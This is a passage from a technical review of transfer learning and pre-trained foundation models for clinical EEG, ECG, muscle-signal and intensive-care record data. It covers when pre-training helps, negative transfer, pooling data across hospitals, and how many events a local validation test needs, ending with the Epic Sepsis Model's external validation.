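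Pre-training looks more useful for patient-independent detection. The 657-person sleep-staging study also fine-tuned its networks on the Temple seizure collection, which has 675 patients. With the study's own pre-training task, balanced accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.83 when training from scratch, and AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.84. Part of the pre-training data came from other patients at the same hospital, so other hospitals might gain less.

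### What 23 pre-trained encoders add

A pre-trained model's score depends on the design of the network and the classifier on top as well as on the pre-training. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) separated these effects in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* by pairing each of 23 published configurations of EEG encoders, which turn a signal into a representation, with a copy of the same network that had random weights. They froze both networks and trained the same kind of small classifier on each. A random network still scores above chance on some tasks, because random filters leave traces of the signal's rhythms in the output.

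The researchers did this on 34 datasets. They used up to 6,000 windows from each, and no one appeared in both the training and test data. Most of the datasets fall into five families. Two matter directly to hospitals: sleep staging, and clinical tasks such as detecting seizures, Parkinson's disease or abnormal EEGs. The other three come mainly from research on controlling computers with brain signals. They are motor imagery, in which a person imagines moving a hand or foot; event-related potentials, which are brief responses to single events such as a picture appearing; and the rhythms that a flickering light sets up in the brain.

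They then repeated the comparison after giving both heads a set of standard features, which fixed formulas compute from each window without training. These include the signal's power at each frequency and the covariance between electrodes, which measures how the signals at two places on the scalp vary together. The table gives Cohen's kappa, averaged over encoders and datasets.

| Task family | Random weights | Pre-trained | Random weights plus standard features | Pre-trained plus standard features |
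|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.269 | 0.431 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Clinical tasks | 0.258 | 0.363 | 0.511 | 0.514 |
| Flickering lights | 0.120 | 0.175 | 0.387 | 0.389 |
| Motor imagery | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| Event-related potentials | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Pre-training raised kappa by 0.162 on sleep and 0.105 on clinical tasks. It added 0.029 on motor imagery and nothing on event-related potentials, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The average gain over the five task families was 0.070, but it fell to 0.002 once both heads had the standard features. For sleep and clinical tasks, the power at each frequency accounted for most of that fall.

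Two exceptions were REVE, the strongest encoder in the comparison, which added 0.066 on event-related potentials, and LEAD, an encoder pre-trained for Alzheimer's disease, which added 0.058 on clinical tasks. But a hospital that trains only a head on a frozen encoder should also compute the standard features, because they raised the sleep score by more than pre-training did.

The comparison with random weights also shows that a ranking of published models is poor evidence about the effect of pre-training. On one of the flickering-light datasets, the encoder BIOT scored 0.645 with its pre-trained weights and 0.866 with random ones, which was also higher than pre-trained REVE's 0.816.

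### Thirty-two labels per class

Foundation models are supposed to be most useful when labels are scarce, so Maye-Lasserre and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 and 128 labelled windows per class. Their counts include the windows used to choose settings, unlike many of the counts in the ECG and health-record studies. Thirty-two windows per class means 64 labels for a yes-or-no task and 160 for five-class sleep staging.

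The average gain from pre-training was 0.063 with 32 labels per class and 0.069 with 128, so it did not grow as labels became scarcer. Standard features again removed most of the gain, 84% at 32 labels and 94% at 128. Adding the pre-trained representation to the standard features raised kappa by only 0.004 with 32 labels, which could be due to chance.

Tests with a frozen encoder may not show how useful pre-training is as a starting point, so the researchers fine-tuned REVE's 69 million weights on five datasets, one from each family. They compared it with EEGNet trained from scratch on the same windows. The scores are again kappa.

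| Task | REVE fine-tuned, 32 labels per class | EEGNet, 32 labels per class | REVE fine-tuned, all labels | EEGNet, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.389 | 0.264 | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG | 0.345 | 0.110 | 0.586 | 0.532 |
| Flickering lights | 0.133 | 0.072 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Motor imagery | 0.019 | 0.147 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Event-related potentials | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.209 | 0.341 |

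On the two hospital tasks, REVE was well ahead with 32 labels per class and still slightly ahead with all the labels (a few thousand windows). The crossover point for these tasks is therefore at more labels than the datasets contain. On motor imagery and event-related potentials, REVE was behind at both label counts.

How the hospital fine-tunes matters most when labels are few. With 32 labels per class, REVE's lead over a copy with random weights was 0.21 when both encoders stayed frozen. Updating the whole network from the start cut the lead to 0.13, and LoRA cut it to 0.12 even though it changed only 2% of the encoder's weights. Training the head first and then the whole network kept the lead at 0.21. Updating the encoder from the start probably shrinks the lead because a new head makes large errors at first, and training on those errors damages the encoder.

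These counts are of windows, not people. The 64 labels for abnormal EEGs could come from 64 different patients, and a neurologist would have to read each patient's recording. The researchers drew equal numbers of windows from each class and used the rest of the recordings, without labels, to standardise the features.

### What pre-training learns from the signal

To test why pre-training helps with sleep but not with motor imagery, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues deliberately damaged the signal. A window of EEG is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a starting point, or phase. The researchers shifted the phase of each wave by a random amount, using the same shift for all electrodes. This preserves the strength of every frequency and the relations between electrodes, but removes the shapes of the waves in the recording and the timing of events.

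They pre-trained one small version of REVE on Temple recordings scrambled in this way and another on the originals, then froze both and tested them on six datasets of ordinary EEG. The encoder pre-trained on scrambled recordings, which contain no natural waveforms, scored 0.349, and the other scored 0.347. An encoder with random weights scored 0.146. Everything pre-training contributed to these scores could therefore have come from frequencies and relations between electrodes, which is roughly what the standard features measure.

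Training EEGNet on signals scrambled in time shows which tasks depend on timing. Scrambling changed its kappa by less than 0.03 on sleep staging, detecting abnormal EEGs and recognising responses to flickering lights. On motor imagery, kappa fell from 0.440 to 0.168 in one dataset and from 0.395 to 0.075 in another. On event-related potentials it fell from 0.341 to zero, because these are small waves at a fixed delay after an event and scrambling destroys them. Hospital tasks that depend on one brief waveform, such as picking out single epileptic spikes, may also depend on timing, but the experiment did not include one.

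The scrambling experiment also weakens REVE's lead with 32 labels per class. With that many labels, EEGNet trained and tested on scrambled signals scored about 0.42 on sleep staging and 0.32 on abnormal EEGs, about as good as fine-tuned REVE. On the real signals, it scored 0.26 and 0.11. Each round of training used a fresh scramble, so the network never saw the same window twice, which probably kept it from memorising its few examples. A small network trained this way might be a much stronger local-only model than the one in the table.

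Some kinds of scrambling do harm performance. When Bomatter and Gouk shifted the phases separately for each electrode, which also destroys the relations between electrodes, their two smaller networks consistently did worse at sleep staging.

The encoder can learn the harder tasks when pre-training also uses labels, so its design is not the obstacle. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pre-trained the same encoder on each task's own recordings, adding a small penalty for getting the labels wrong. Kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.37 on motor imagery and from 0.005 to 0.28 on event-related potentials, while the error in reconstructing hidden signal grew by less than 1%. When they removed the labels and continued with reconstruction alone, the encoder kept only 22 to 32% of its advantage on motor imagery and 2 to 14% on event-related potentials. A hospital that wants to continue pre-training on its own unlabelled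 EEGs should therefore do so before using its labels, because doing it afterwards could undo what the encoder learned from them. The loss on sleep staging and abnormal EEGs was small, however.

### The case for EEG foundation models

Much of this evidence against EEG foundation models comes from frozen encoders, while most users fine-tune. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, full fine-tuning was significantly better than head-only tuning for 9 of the 12 models. In the same study, on a four-way motor-imagery dataset with nine people, CBraMod reached a balanced accuracy of 53.0% after fine-tuning on the other people's data, against 46.8% for the best model trained from scratch. Several fine-tuned foundation models also did well on a flickering-light dataset with only 12 labelled trials per class, which fits the finding that pre-training captures rhythms.

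Foundation models lost their advantage on motor imagery when the labels came from a single person. With fewer than 30 trials per class from the person tested, the best models without pre-training beat the best fully fine-tuned foundation model on all three motor-imagery datasets, by 3 to 10 points. On the nine-person dataset, a classical method that combines spatial filters with a linear classifier scored highest, at 60.6%, while CBraMod scored 50.3%. The evidence for using foundation models to adapt to one person is weak in both seizure detection and motor imagery.

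A second argument is that the pre-training task may be the problem and that better tasks are possible. The network pre-trained to estimate time gaps reached a kappa of 0.43 on motor imagery after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.37 for a network trained from scratch and 0.39 for one pre-trained to fill in hidden signal. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did not test time-gap estimation. They tested several other tasks, including telling real windows from scrambled ones, and none closed the gap to supervised training.

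The effect of scale is still an open question. Their own pre-training runs used at most 69 million weights and 23,000 hours of distinct EEG. Some newer encoders are several times larger, and one, SingLEM, was pre-trained on 357,000 hours. But in *EEG-FM-Compass*, SingLEM scored 51% on abnormal EEGs after full fine-tuning, which is what guessing would give, and 57% when it learned from a patient's first seizure.

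## When transfer does worse than training from scratch

Negative transfer means that a transferred model does worse than the same kind of model trained from scratch on the target data. Some of the poor results described so far do not fit that definition. Frozen EEG encoders did worse than a small network trained from scratch, but the two also differed in design. Head-only fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch at 3,000 to 5,000 intensive-care patients, but full fine-tuning of the same pre-trained network still did better than training from scratch.

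*Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) shows how much a network's design can affect accuracy. On a four-way motor-imagery task with nine people, CBraMod reached 48% accuracy when fine-tuned from its pre-trained weights and 34% when trained from random weights, so pre-training helped it. ShallowConvNet, a much smaller network with no pre-training, reached 70%. The small network is the better choice of the two, but transfer did not make the large one worse.

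### A target larger than the source

Nguyen and Do (2024), in *Transfer Learning in ECG Diagnosis*, tested the common assumption that pre-training always helps. They used three convolutional networks and three recurrent ones, which read a signal step by step and carry a memory forward. They pre-trained each network on one labeled ECG collection, replaced its last layer, and updated all the weights on another. For comparison, they trained the same networks from random weights.

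With PTB-XL as the source (17,441 training recordings), fine-tuning beat training from scratch for nearly every network and target, although the average gain was small on a collection from the US state of Georgia. But networks pre-trained on CPSC2018 (4,603 recordings) or the Georgia collection (6,895) and fine-tuned on PTB-XL scored slightly worse on average than networks trained on PTB-XL alone. Fine-tuning helped most on two small targets with 349 and 554 training recordings.

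To test whether the size of the target dataset was the reason, Nguyen and Do fine-tuned the three convolutional networks pre-trained on the Georgia collection on 500 to 9,000 PTB-XL recordings. The gain from pre-training was largest at 500 recordings and disappeared by about 6,000. Bazi and colleagues found that training from scratch caught up earlier on PTB-XL, at 1,300 to 2,600 recordings, even though their source dataset was 50 times larger. Their pre-training used no labels, so the size of the source is not all that matters.

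Most of the losses came from the recurrent networks. Nguyen and Do suggest that convolutional layers learn peaks and troughs that look alike in every ECG, while a recurrent network's memory is more specific to the data it was first trained on. The training settings may be just as important, because Nguyen and Do used a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 0.01 throughout, ten times the usual default for their training method, and recurrent networks are prone to instability.

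Large updates during fine-tuning can remove much of the benefit of pre-training. In an EEG experiment, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fine-tuned REVE to recognise responses to flickering lights, then froze it and tested it on sleep staging and abnormal EEGs. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it kept 87% of the benefit that pre-training had brought to those two tasks, and with 0.001 it kept 26%. Its score on the flickering lights was almost the same in both cases (0.890 and 0.883), so the loss could not be detected from that score.

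The small loss on PTB-XL is also uncertain. Nguyen and Do report no repeated runs, and for each network they kept the training pass with the best score on the test set. This inflates every score, especially for networks whose scores vary most between passes.

A mismatch between source and target data can make pre-training harmful even when the target dataset isn't large. *DiffEEG* (2026) compares fine-tuning from random weights with fine-tuning from weights pre-trained on the seizure-free parts of the Temple seizure collection. Pre-training raised F1 by 0.028 on a seizure dataset, but lowered it by 0.043 on sleep staging and by 0.040 on depression detection. In *NOMAD-EEG* (2026), pre-training gave large gains on three clinical datasets, but on a two-class depression dataset the network did just as well from random weights.

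### Too few labels for fine-tuning

The clearest example of harm from very few labels comes from muscle signals, which vary between people much as EEGs do. *Deep Transfer-Learning for patient specific model re-calibration* (Lehmler, Saif-ur-Rehman and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to recognise hand and finger movements from electrodes on the arm. Each person made every movement six times, for five seconds each. The researchers trained a network on everyone else, fine-tuned it on one to five of the new person's repetitions, and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy for the network that read the raw signal.

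| People | Repetitions used | Source model unchanged | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 without amputations, 17 movements | 1 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 30 without amputations, 17 movements | 5 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 11 with amputations, 17 movements | 1 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 11 with amputations, 17 movements | 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 11 with amputations, 17 movements | 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
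| 10 without amputations, 12 movements | 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 10 without amputations, 12 movements | 4 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10 without amputations, 12 movements | 5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In the two smaller groups, fine-tuning on one repetition cut accuracy by 14 and 21 points compared with using the source model unadapted. The fine-tuned network was still far more accurate than one trained from scratch, so this is not negative transfer as defined above.

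The adaptation threshold seems to lie between four and five repetitions for both groups, but that is partly an artefact of the changing test set. The models are tested on the repetitions left over from training, so the test set shrinks from five repetitions to one as the training set grows from one to five. This is why the unchanged model's score falls, even though it isn't trained on any of them. In the last group, its score dropped by 0.24 between one training repetition and five, while the fine-tuned network's score rose by only 0.04. The threshold might have been different if a different repetition had been held back.

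Lehmler and colleagues retrained the network on one repetition, which is 85 seconds of signal for 17 movements. That may be too little to adjust a whole network, but retraining only the first or only the last layer made no noticeable difference. The way they stopped training may better explain the poor result. They stopped when accuracy no longer improved on a random tenth of the training windows. Those windows came from the same repetitions as the rest, so accuracy on them would keep improving even if the network was memorising one repetition. They also kept the settings from the original training, and say that other settings might have worked better with so little data.

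### Too much fitting to one patient

More data from a patient can also make a fine-tuned model worse. *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* describes a seizure detector for electrodes implanted in or on the brain. Surgeons place these differently in each patient, so the network processes each channel separately and combines them using one learned number per channel. The researchers pre-trained it on data from 5 to 15 other patients, then fine-tuned it on either one of the target patient's seizures or all but one.

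The first dataset has continuous recordings from 18 patients, with 2,321 hours of signal and 244 seizures. On this dataset, fine-tuning on one of a patient's seizures worked better than fine-tuning on all but one. The version built on EEGNet had a median F1 of 0.79 after one seizure, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary EEGNet trained from scratch on all but one of the patient's seizures. The second dataset has 16 patients and only 14 hours of signal, mostly from the minutes around each seizure. One seizure was not enough on this dataset, and the network did best when fine-tuned on all but one (0.82, against 0.80 for EEGNet).

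The researchers' explanation is that a single seizure is enough to set the per-channel numbers, while training on more seizures shifts the shared part of the network towards one patient. When the pre-training data has little variety, the shared part is weaker to begin with, so this shift does less harm. This is plausible, but the number of weight updates probably differed too. Fine-tuning ran for up to ten passes through the data in either case, and patients in the long recordings had about 14 seizures each, so training on all but one probably meant many more updates. Fewer passes might have prevented the drop in performance.

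The comparison with EEGNet also mixes the effects of pre-training and network design, because the new network takes in 105 seconds of signal at a time and EEGNet takes in five. The researchers chose between using one seizure and many for each dataset after seeing both results, but a hospital would have to choose before knowing which works better.

### Local practice

If a model predicts partly from how a hospital works, training it at that hospital gives it an advantage that no other hospital's data can supply. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) describes a model that deliberately uses such information. It takes in both the measurements and notes and when staff made them, since staff monitor sicker patients more closely. One of its tasks was to predict which sepsis patients still alive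 after 72 hours would later die in hospital.

The model was trained on each of MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU in turn, then tested on the other two, both unchanged and after fine-tuning. The scores are AUROCs.

| Target | Trained on the target | Source | Source model unchanged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.886 | MIMIC-IV | 0.846 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.886 | eICU | 0.841 | 0.853 |
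| MIMIC-IV | 0.879 | MIMIC-III | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.879 | eICU | 0.851 | 0.872 |
| eICU | 0.862 | MIMIC-III | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| eICU | 0.862 | MIMIC-IV | 0.844 | 0.857 |

The model trained on the target data did better than the transferred model in all six transfer directions. Fine-tuning always helped but never closed the gap, which ranged from 0.005 to 0.033. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that institution-specific patterns matter.

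The results only partly fit that explanation. Although MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital, MIMIC-III was a worse source for MIMIC-IV than eICU. The kinds of text available may explain this better. MIMIC-III has nursing notes at 94% of time steps, the MIMIC-IV data have only radiology and microbiology reports, and eICU has no text. A model trained on MIMIC-III without text scored 0.857, so a text-free model transferred from eICU (0.853) would have scored almost as well.

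Liang and colleagues also trained on 146 of the eICU hospitals and tested on the other 62. The average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.862 when training and testing on all of eICU. If local monitoring habits were crucial, AUROC should have dropped more at the unseen hospitals. All three targets are also large, with 15,415 to 32,837 stays, which is roughly the size at which Londschien and colleagues found that source data stop helping. The loss may therefore have more to do with the size of the targets than with local monitoring habits.

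Other studies of hospital records found no such loss. In *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026), pre-training on NHIRD, Taiwan's national insurance records, raised the AUROC for death within 90 days in MIMIC-IV from 0.888 to 0.914, even though care and coding differ greatly between the two countries. Pre-training on MIMIC-IV itself gave 0.924. The scores varied by 0.002 to 0.003 across five runs. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), models trained at other hospitals and then fine-tuned on all of the target hospital's data came close to models trained on the target alone.

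### Adding more hospitals

A hospital can also pool outside data with its own and train one model on both. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this with the 12 largest hospitals in eICU, using data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict death. In most experiments they trained on 1,500 patients from each hospital and tested on 400.

Adding patients from hospital 443 (eICU identifies hospitals by number) raised a logistic regression's AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 199, a model trained on all the local data scored 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the other hospitals made no difference.

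After adding data from three other hospitals, local patients make up only about a quarter of the training data. Logistic regression weights every patient equally, so the outside hospitals dominate the fit whether or not they resemble the target. The toy model's equal mixture did harm for the same reason. A flexible model can fit several hospitals at once, which may be why an LSTM at hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

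Models trained on outside data sometimes do better than models trained on local data. At hospital 73, a model trained on data from hospital 199 scored 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own data. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so 1,500 patients there include fewer than 30 deaths, and a model can probably learn more from a hospital with more deaths.

These differences are only slightly above the noise. At most of the hospitals, a test set of 400 patients contains about 20 to 40 deaths, and a single AUROC based on 30 deaths has a standard error of about 0.045. Shen and colleagues averaged 25 runs per result, which reduces the error, but a change of 0.01 still means little.

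An average can also hide harm to some patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same 12 hospitals and added 1,000 patients from one hospital to 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the median choice raised it by 0.6, but the worst choice lowered it by 4.1. Similarly, in *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second set of chest X-rays lowered performance for the worst-served group of patients in 43% of cases.

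### Do the losses survive a fair comparison?

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues ran the same hyperparameter search for pre-trained and random weights, choosing a learning rate separately for each. With all the labels, pre-trained REVE beat its randomly initialized copy on all five tasks, by 0.05 to 0.28 in kappa, whether they froze the model, used LoRA or updated all the weights. With 32 labels per class, it was level with the copy on motor imagery and event-related potentials, and ahead on the rest. So when both were tuned the same way, unsuitable pre-training did not improve results, but it did not make them worse than starting from random weights.

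Pre-training does not help every model. In one comparison in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a pre-trained network had an average AUROC of 0.570, while the same network with random weights had 0.667. The gap was between 9 and 10 points in each of three repeats, so it is unlikely to be chance. In another comparison in the same paper, pre-trained REVE scored 19 points higher than copies of it with random weights.

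Most reported losses are much smaller than 9 points, and scores from randomly initialized networks vary from draw to draw. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) repeated its random-weight baseline and found that two draws differed by 0.030 on average. The largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on one dataset (0.857 against 0.741). Those networks were frozen, and fine-tuning may reduce the variation, but the losses of 0.043 and 0.040 in *DiffEEG* are not much larger than the average difference between two draws. The losses that Liang and colleagues found are smaller still. All six are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they rest on only three target-trained scores, so one lucky run would affect two comparisons.

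### Does gentler fine-tuning help?

If transfer does worse because fine-tuning changes the network too much, restricting the change with LoRA should help, but it does so only sometimes. On event-related potentials, with all the labels, REVE reached a kappa of 0.209 after full fine-tuning and 0.284 with LoRA, but EEGNet trained from scratch reached 0.341. On PTB-XL, Bazi and colleagues' network ended up about three points behind training from scratch with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. LoRA cannot make up for what pre-training failed to learn, and it limits how much the network can learn from the labels.

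With 32 labels per class, training the head first preserved more of REVE's lead over a randomly initialized copy than LoRA did. The difference came mainly from the flickering-lights task, where the lead was 0.38 with the head trained first, 0.08 after full fine-tuning and 0.07 with LoRA.

Early stopping works only if the validation data differ from the training data in the way that future data will. A patient-specific model therefore needs a later seizure or a separate repetition for validation, and a hospital model needs different patients. If a patient has only one labelled seizure, none is left for validation, so the number of training passes has to be chosen using other patients' data.

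In theory, shrinkage is the most promising remedy, because it should avoid large losses once there are enough patients to choose the penalty well. But none of the five main studies above compares its losses with those under shrinkage.

### Signs available beforehand

The easiest sign to check is whether the target has more labelled cases than the source. If it does, as in the ECG study, there is little reason to expect transfer to help. Li and colleagues' ECG experiments and *DiffEEG* suggest that how closely the new task resembles the pre-training is also a useful sign, but nobody has a reliable way to measure this.

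Shen and colleagues tried to measure how similar two hospitals are by training a classifier to tell which one a patient came from. If the classifier can only guess, the hospitals are alike, and if it is nearly always right, they are very different. Across the 132 ordered pairs of hospitals, this score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model moved from one to the other, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The score worked equally well without outcome labels, so a hospital can compute it before labelling any patients, though it needs patient-level records from both hospitals. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the change in AUROC.

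Choosing the hospitals with the best similarity scores improved overall AUROC in the two hospitals where Shen and colleagues tried it. At hospital 199, however, accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Only 42 of that hospital's 2,529 patients were Black, so the figure probably reflects a few patients. Tan and colleagues tested whether the similarity score predicted accuracy within racial groups and found no significant relationship.

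They found that the gap between the share of patients a model flags and the share who die was a stronger predictor. When adding a hospital narrowed that gap for a group, accuracy for the group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, since accuracy cannot exceed one minus the gap. The gap is also not really available beforehand, because computing it requires local outcomes and a trained combined model.

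With a few hundred labelled local patients, a hospital can run a better test by trying each outside hospital's model on them unchanged. A model's performance at another hospital correlated at 0.47 with the effect of adding data from the model's original hospital. The test can use a simple model, because moving between hospitals changed performance similarly for logistic regression and boosted trees (correlation 0.76), though less similarly for boosted trees and LSTMs (0.47). However, Lehmler and colleagues found that good performance before fine-tuning was not a clear indicator that fine-tuning would succeed.

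*Label-efficient Time Series Representation Learning* (Eldele, Ragab and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which dynamic time warping, applied to raw signals, predicted how well networks transferred between datasets. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two signals in time until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. It needs no trained model, but the review gives no figures for how well it predicts transfer between patients or hospitals.

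A small experiment with a frozen copy of a pre-trained network may be the most informative way to test whether pre-training will help. With 32 labels per class, frozen REVE was no better than a randomly initialized copy on motor imagery and event-related potentials, and full fine-tuning with the same labels did not help there either. On sleep staging and abnormal EEGs, it was far ahead both when frozen and after fine-tuning. The experiment was a less reliable guide to results with more labels, because with all of them pre-training gave REVE a lead of 0.12 on motor imagery and 0.10 on event-related potentials.

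A hospital with more labels can train one model from pre-trained weights and another from random weights and compare them, instead of predicting whether transfer will help. With a few thousand labelled windows and a single graphics card, each run took Maye-Lasserre and colleagues 83 seconds from pre-trained weights and 107 seconds from random ones.

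## Testing an adapted model before clinical use

A hospital may need only a few dozen labelled cases to adapt a model, but it needs many more to measure how well the adapted model works. Patients used to adapt the model or to choose the adaptation settings cannot be included in the test.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose that a model catches 80% of the events in a test. If the test contains n events, the 95% margin of error on that sensitivity is about

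1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

| Events in the test | Margin, in percentage points | Patients needed if 10% have the event | Patients needed if 2% have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 385 | 4 | 3,850 | 19,250 |

If a test includes 50 events and the measured sensitivity is 80%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many events. Tests usually include enough patients without the event to estimate specificity precisely. For example, a test of 5,000 patients at a 2% event rate includes 4,900 without the event, which gives a margin of about 1 point on a specificity of 80%.

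The formula assumes independent events, so 100 seizures from only ten patients give a wider margin than the table suggests.

Showing that adaptation improved a model takes even more events. Suppose the unchanged model catches 76 of 100 events and the adapted one catches 80. If the two models disagree on ten events, the adapted model caught seven of them and the unchanged model caught the other three. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so 100 events are too few to show whether the adaptation helped.

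Published guidance used to give fixed minimum sample sizes. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, scored six published models on test sets of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have more than 250 events and 250 non-events if possible.

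Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no single sample size suits every model. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0% to about 30% across the studies. A hospital that ran one study of this size could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one.

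Riley and colleagues then calculated how many patients a new test of the same model would need. Estimating the AUROC to within about 0.05 takes 347 patients, 149 of them with the event. Estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. The observed risk at a given predicted risk varies between simulated studies by about 5 to 15 percentage points with 949 patients, and by 20 to 25 points with 100 events. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 would take 2,137 patients, and they doubt the gain is worth it.

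Their free software needs the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the spread of predicted risks. A hospital can measure the spread without labels by running the model on its own past patients. It should do so because a hospital whose patients are more alike in risk needs a larger test set.

By these standards, the label counts in most few-label studies are far too small for testing. A hospital that adapts a model with 64 events and 64 non-events still needs at least another 100 events to test it, and several hundred if it intends to show doctors the predicted risks.

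### Why a published label count may not hold locally

The result of adaptation depends on which patients happen to supply the labels, as the intensive-care thresholds showed, and it can depend even more on which patients are chosen for testing.

*CiTrus* (2024) describes a network pre-trained on sleep EEG and fine-tuned on small shares of other datasets, including muscle signals, ECGs and pulse recordings. Earlier papers had used a single fixed split for four of these datasets. The researchers instead rotated the test set and compared how much results varied with the choice of test set and with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data.

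On the ECG dataset, the variance in scores between test sets was 4 to 47 times the variance between seeds, depending on the network and the number of labels. The standard deviation was therefore 2 to 7 times as large. Running an experiment with ten seeds on one test set would make the result look much more certain than it is. The researchers recommend averaging over several test sets.

The difference was usually much smaller on the muscle and epilepsy datasets. One likely reason is that the researchers held out whole people in the ECG, pulse and movement datasets but shuffled the windows in the others. Shuffled test sets resemble each other, so they hide the variation a hospital will see with new patients.

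With 0.5% of the ECG labels, the fewest tested, the benefit of pre-training also depended on the measure. The best pre-trained version had an accuracy of 82%, against 69% for the best network without pre-training, with standard deviations of 12 and 15 points. Their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.555, so pre-training hardly improved the ranking.

*CiTrus* includes the validation labels in its small label count, whereas the 128-label result for coded health records also relied on validation sets of several thousand patients. But the small sample in *CiTrus* always included at least one window from every person outside the test set, so a hospital with the same number of windows from only two or three people would probably get worse results.

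An average can also hide patients for whom the model works badly. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software. They trained it on records from their own health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, and tested it on later visits. These are some of the results:

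| Group | Visits | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Most urgent on arrival | 1,245 | 227 | 0.74 |
| Admitted from obstetrics | 1,397 | 1 | 0.80 |

The model scored much higher overall than on patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Part of the overall score comes from distinguishing these patients from people well enough to go home, which doctors can do without a model.

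The obstetric row is worthless because it is based on one sepsis case, although its reported confidence interval is narrow (0.78 to 0.81). Under another definition of sepsis, obstetrics again had one case, and the AUROC was 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Dutta and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the visits, which cannot show how much the score would change with different sepsis patients when there is only one to resample. A hospital should therefore check the number of events in each subgroup before the interval.

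How well an alarm cut-off works also depends on how common the event is. If 10% of patients have the event, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% will be correct in 31% of its alarms. If 2% have it, only 8% of the alarms will be correct, even though the model ranks patients just as well. After recalibration, the hospital still has to decide what level of risk should set off an alarm.

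Choosing that cut-off also requires events. With 20 events, a hospital can find a cut-off that catches 16 of them, but the margin of error on that 80% sensitivity is about 18 percentage points. The hospital then needs to test the cut-off on other patients, because a cut-off usually performs better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression developed on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on 38,455 stays at their hospital, from December 2018 to October 2019. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the researchers called this the first independent validation.

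Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, enough to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error under 2 percentage points. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the hospital's cut-off, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged about 6,900 stays, or 18% of the total. About 840 of the flagged stays (12%) had sepsis, which was 33% of all sepsis cases.

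Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It also objected to the cut-off, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that a low cut-off suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

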